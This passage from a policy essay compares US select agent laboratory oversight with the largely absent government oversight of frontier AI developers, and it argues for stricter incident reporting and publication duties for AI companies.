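The select agent programme gives the government several chances to discover a problem without waiting for a report. The table compares laboratories under the programme with frontier AI developers in the United States. The information on laboratories comes from Anderson-Samways and Acharya.

| Power | Select agent laboratories | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Registration, after an inspection and FBI background checks | None needed to train or test a model |
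| Inspection | Every three years and at least once in between, often unannounced | No routine government inspections; yearly private audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Approval of experiments | Needed for a few dangerous kinds | None |
| Suspension | The regulator can suspend or revoke registration | No regulator has an equivalent power |

The laboratory regulators use these powers. From 2003 to 2016 they suspended or revoked the registrations of ten institutions, when about 300 were registered. From 2014 to 2021 they received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and the regulators refused eight of those.

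Anderson-Samways and Acharya take these figures as evidence that the programme works. All three former CDC officials they interviewed agreed that registration was effective, though former officials might be expected to think so. The figures show that the regulator sometimes says no, but they don't show how many dangerous practices it missed. CDC inspectors did miss the infection at Texas A&M.

According to Booth, no law governs the security of AI models that a developer uses only internally. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says the United States also has no comprehensive federal system for audits, incident reports or reviews before release. No inspector could have overruled OpenAI's staff when they decided on 27 June to let a suspicious test continue. Officials mostly acted after the attack. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August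 asking for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

The lack of inspections at AI developers is a reason for a stricter reporting duty. A laboratory can send a short notice because its regulator already knows the building and can send inspectors, but a one-paragraph notice from an AI developer may be almost everything the state learns about the incident. The state therefore needs either a fuller report or the power to ask questions.

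Developers might also find a stricter duty easier to accept than laboratories would. Texas A&M would have risked its permission to do the research by reporting its *Brucella* case, but an AI developer has no such permission to lose. If governments introduce licences, developers will have a new reason to hide incidents.

Copying the laboratory system in full would be difficult. The select agent programme relies on its own inspectors, but a government hiring inspectors for AI would struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Registration can also be slow. One of the former officials said that a researcher at her laboratory faced a wait of about a year. An AI developer might release several new models in that time. Reporting rules need fewer experts and could start sooner.

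### Ownership

Many of the laboratories whose accidents became public belonged to universities or governments. The Sunshine Project could demand Texas A&M's records because Texas A&M is a state university. Public-records laws don't generally give outsiders the same access to a private company's files. The emails about the Medicare intrusion came out because OpenAI had written to a government agency, and a senator could ask the government for them. If the victim had been a private insurer, the emails might have stayed secret.

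Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness, as the Soviet army's secrecy at Sverdlovsk showed. Some laboratories are also private. Outsiders know little about the experiments these run, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu. In this respect, an AI developer is much more like a private biotechnology company than a university.

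AI developers also have trade secrets to protect, as well as their reputations. A full account of an incident might show competitors how a company trains its models or what instructions it gives them. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, but a company can also use it to justify leaving out embarrassing details. For example, readers of OpenAI's August report can't tell whether the missing instructions were commercially valuable, embarrassing or both.

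Since outsiders can't request the records, developers should have a stricter duty to publish than public laboratories do. They could still withhold real trade secrets if an independent reviewer had seen the full version. METR did something like this after the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. That assurance is useful, but it covers only what the researchers saw in six days, and OpenAI had chosen to give them access.
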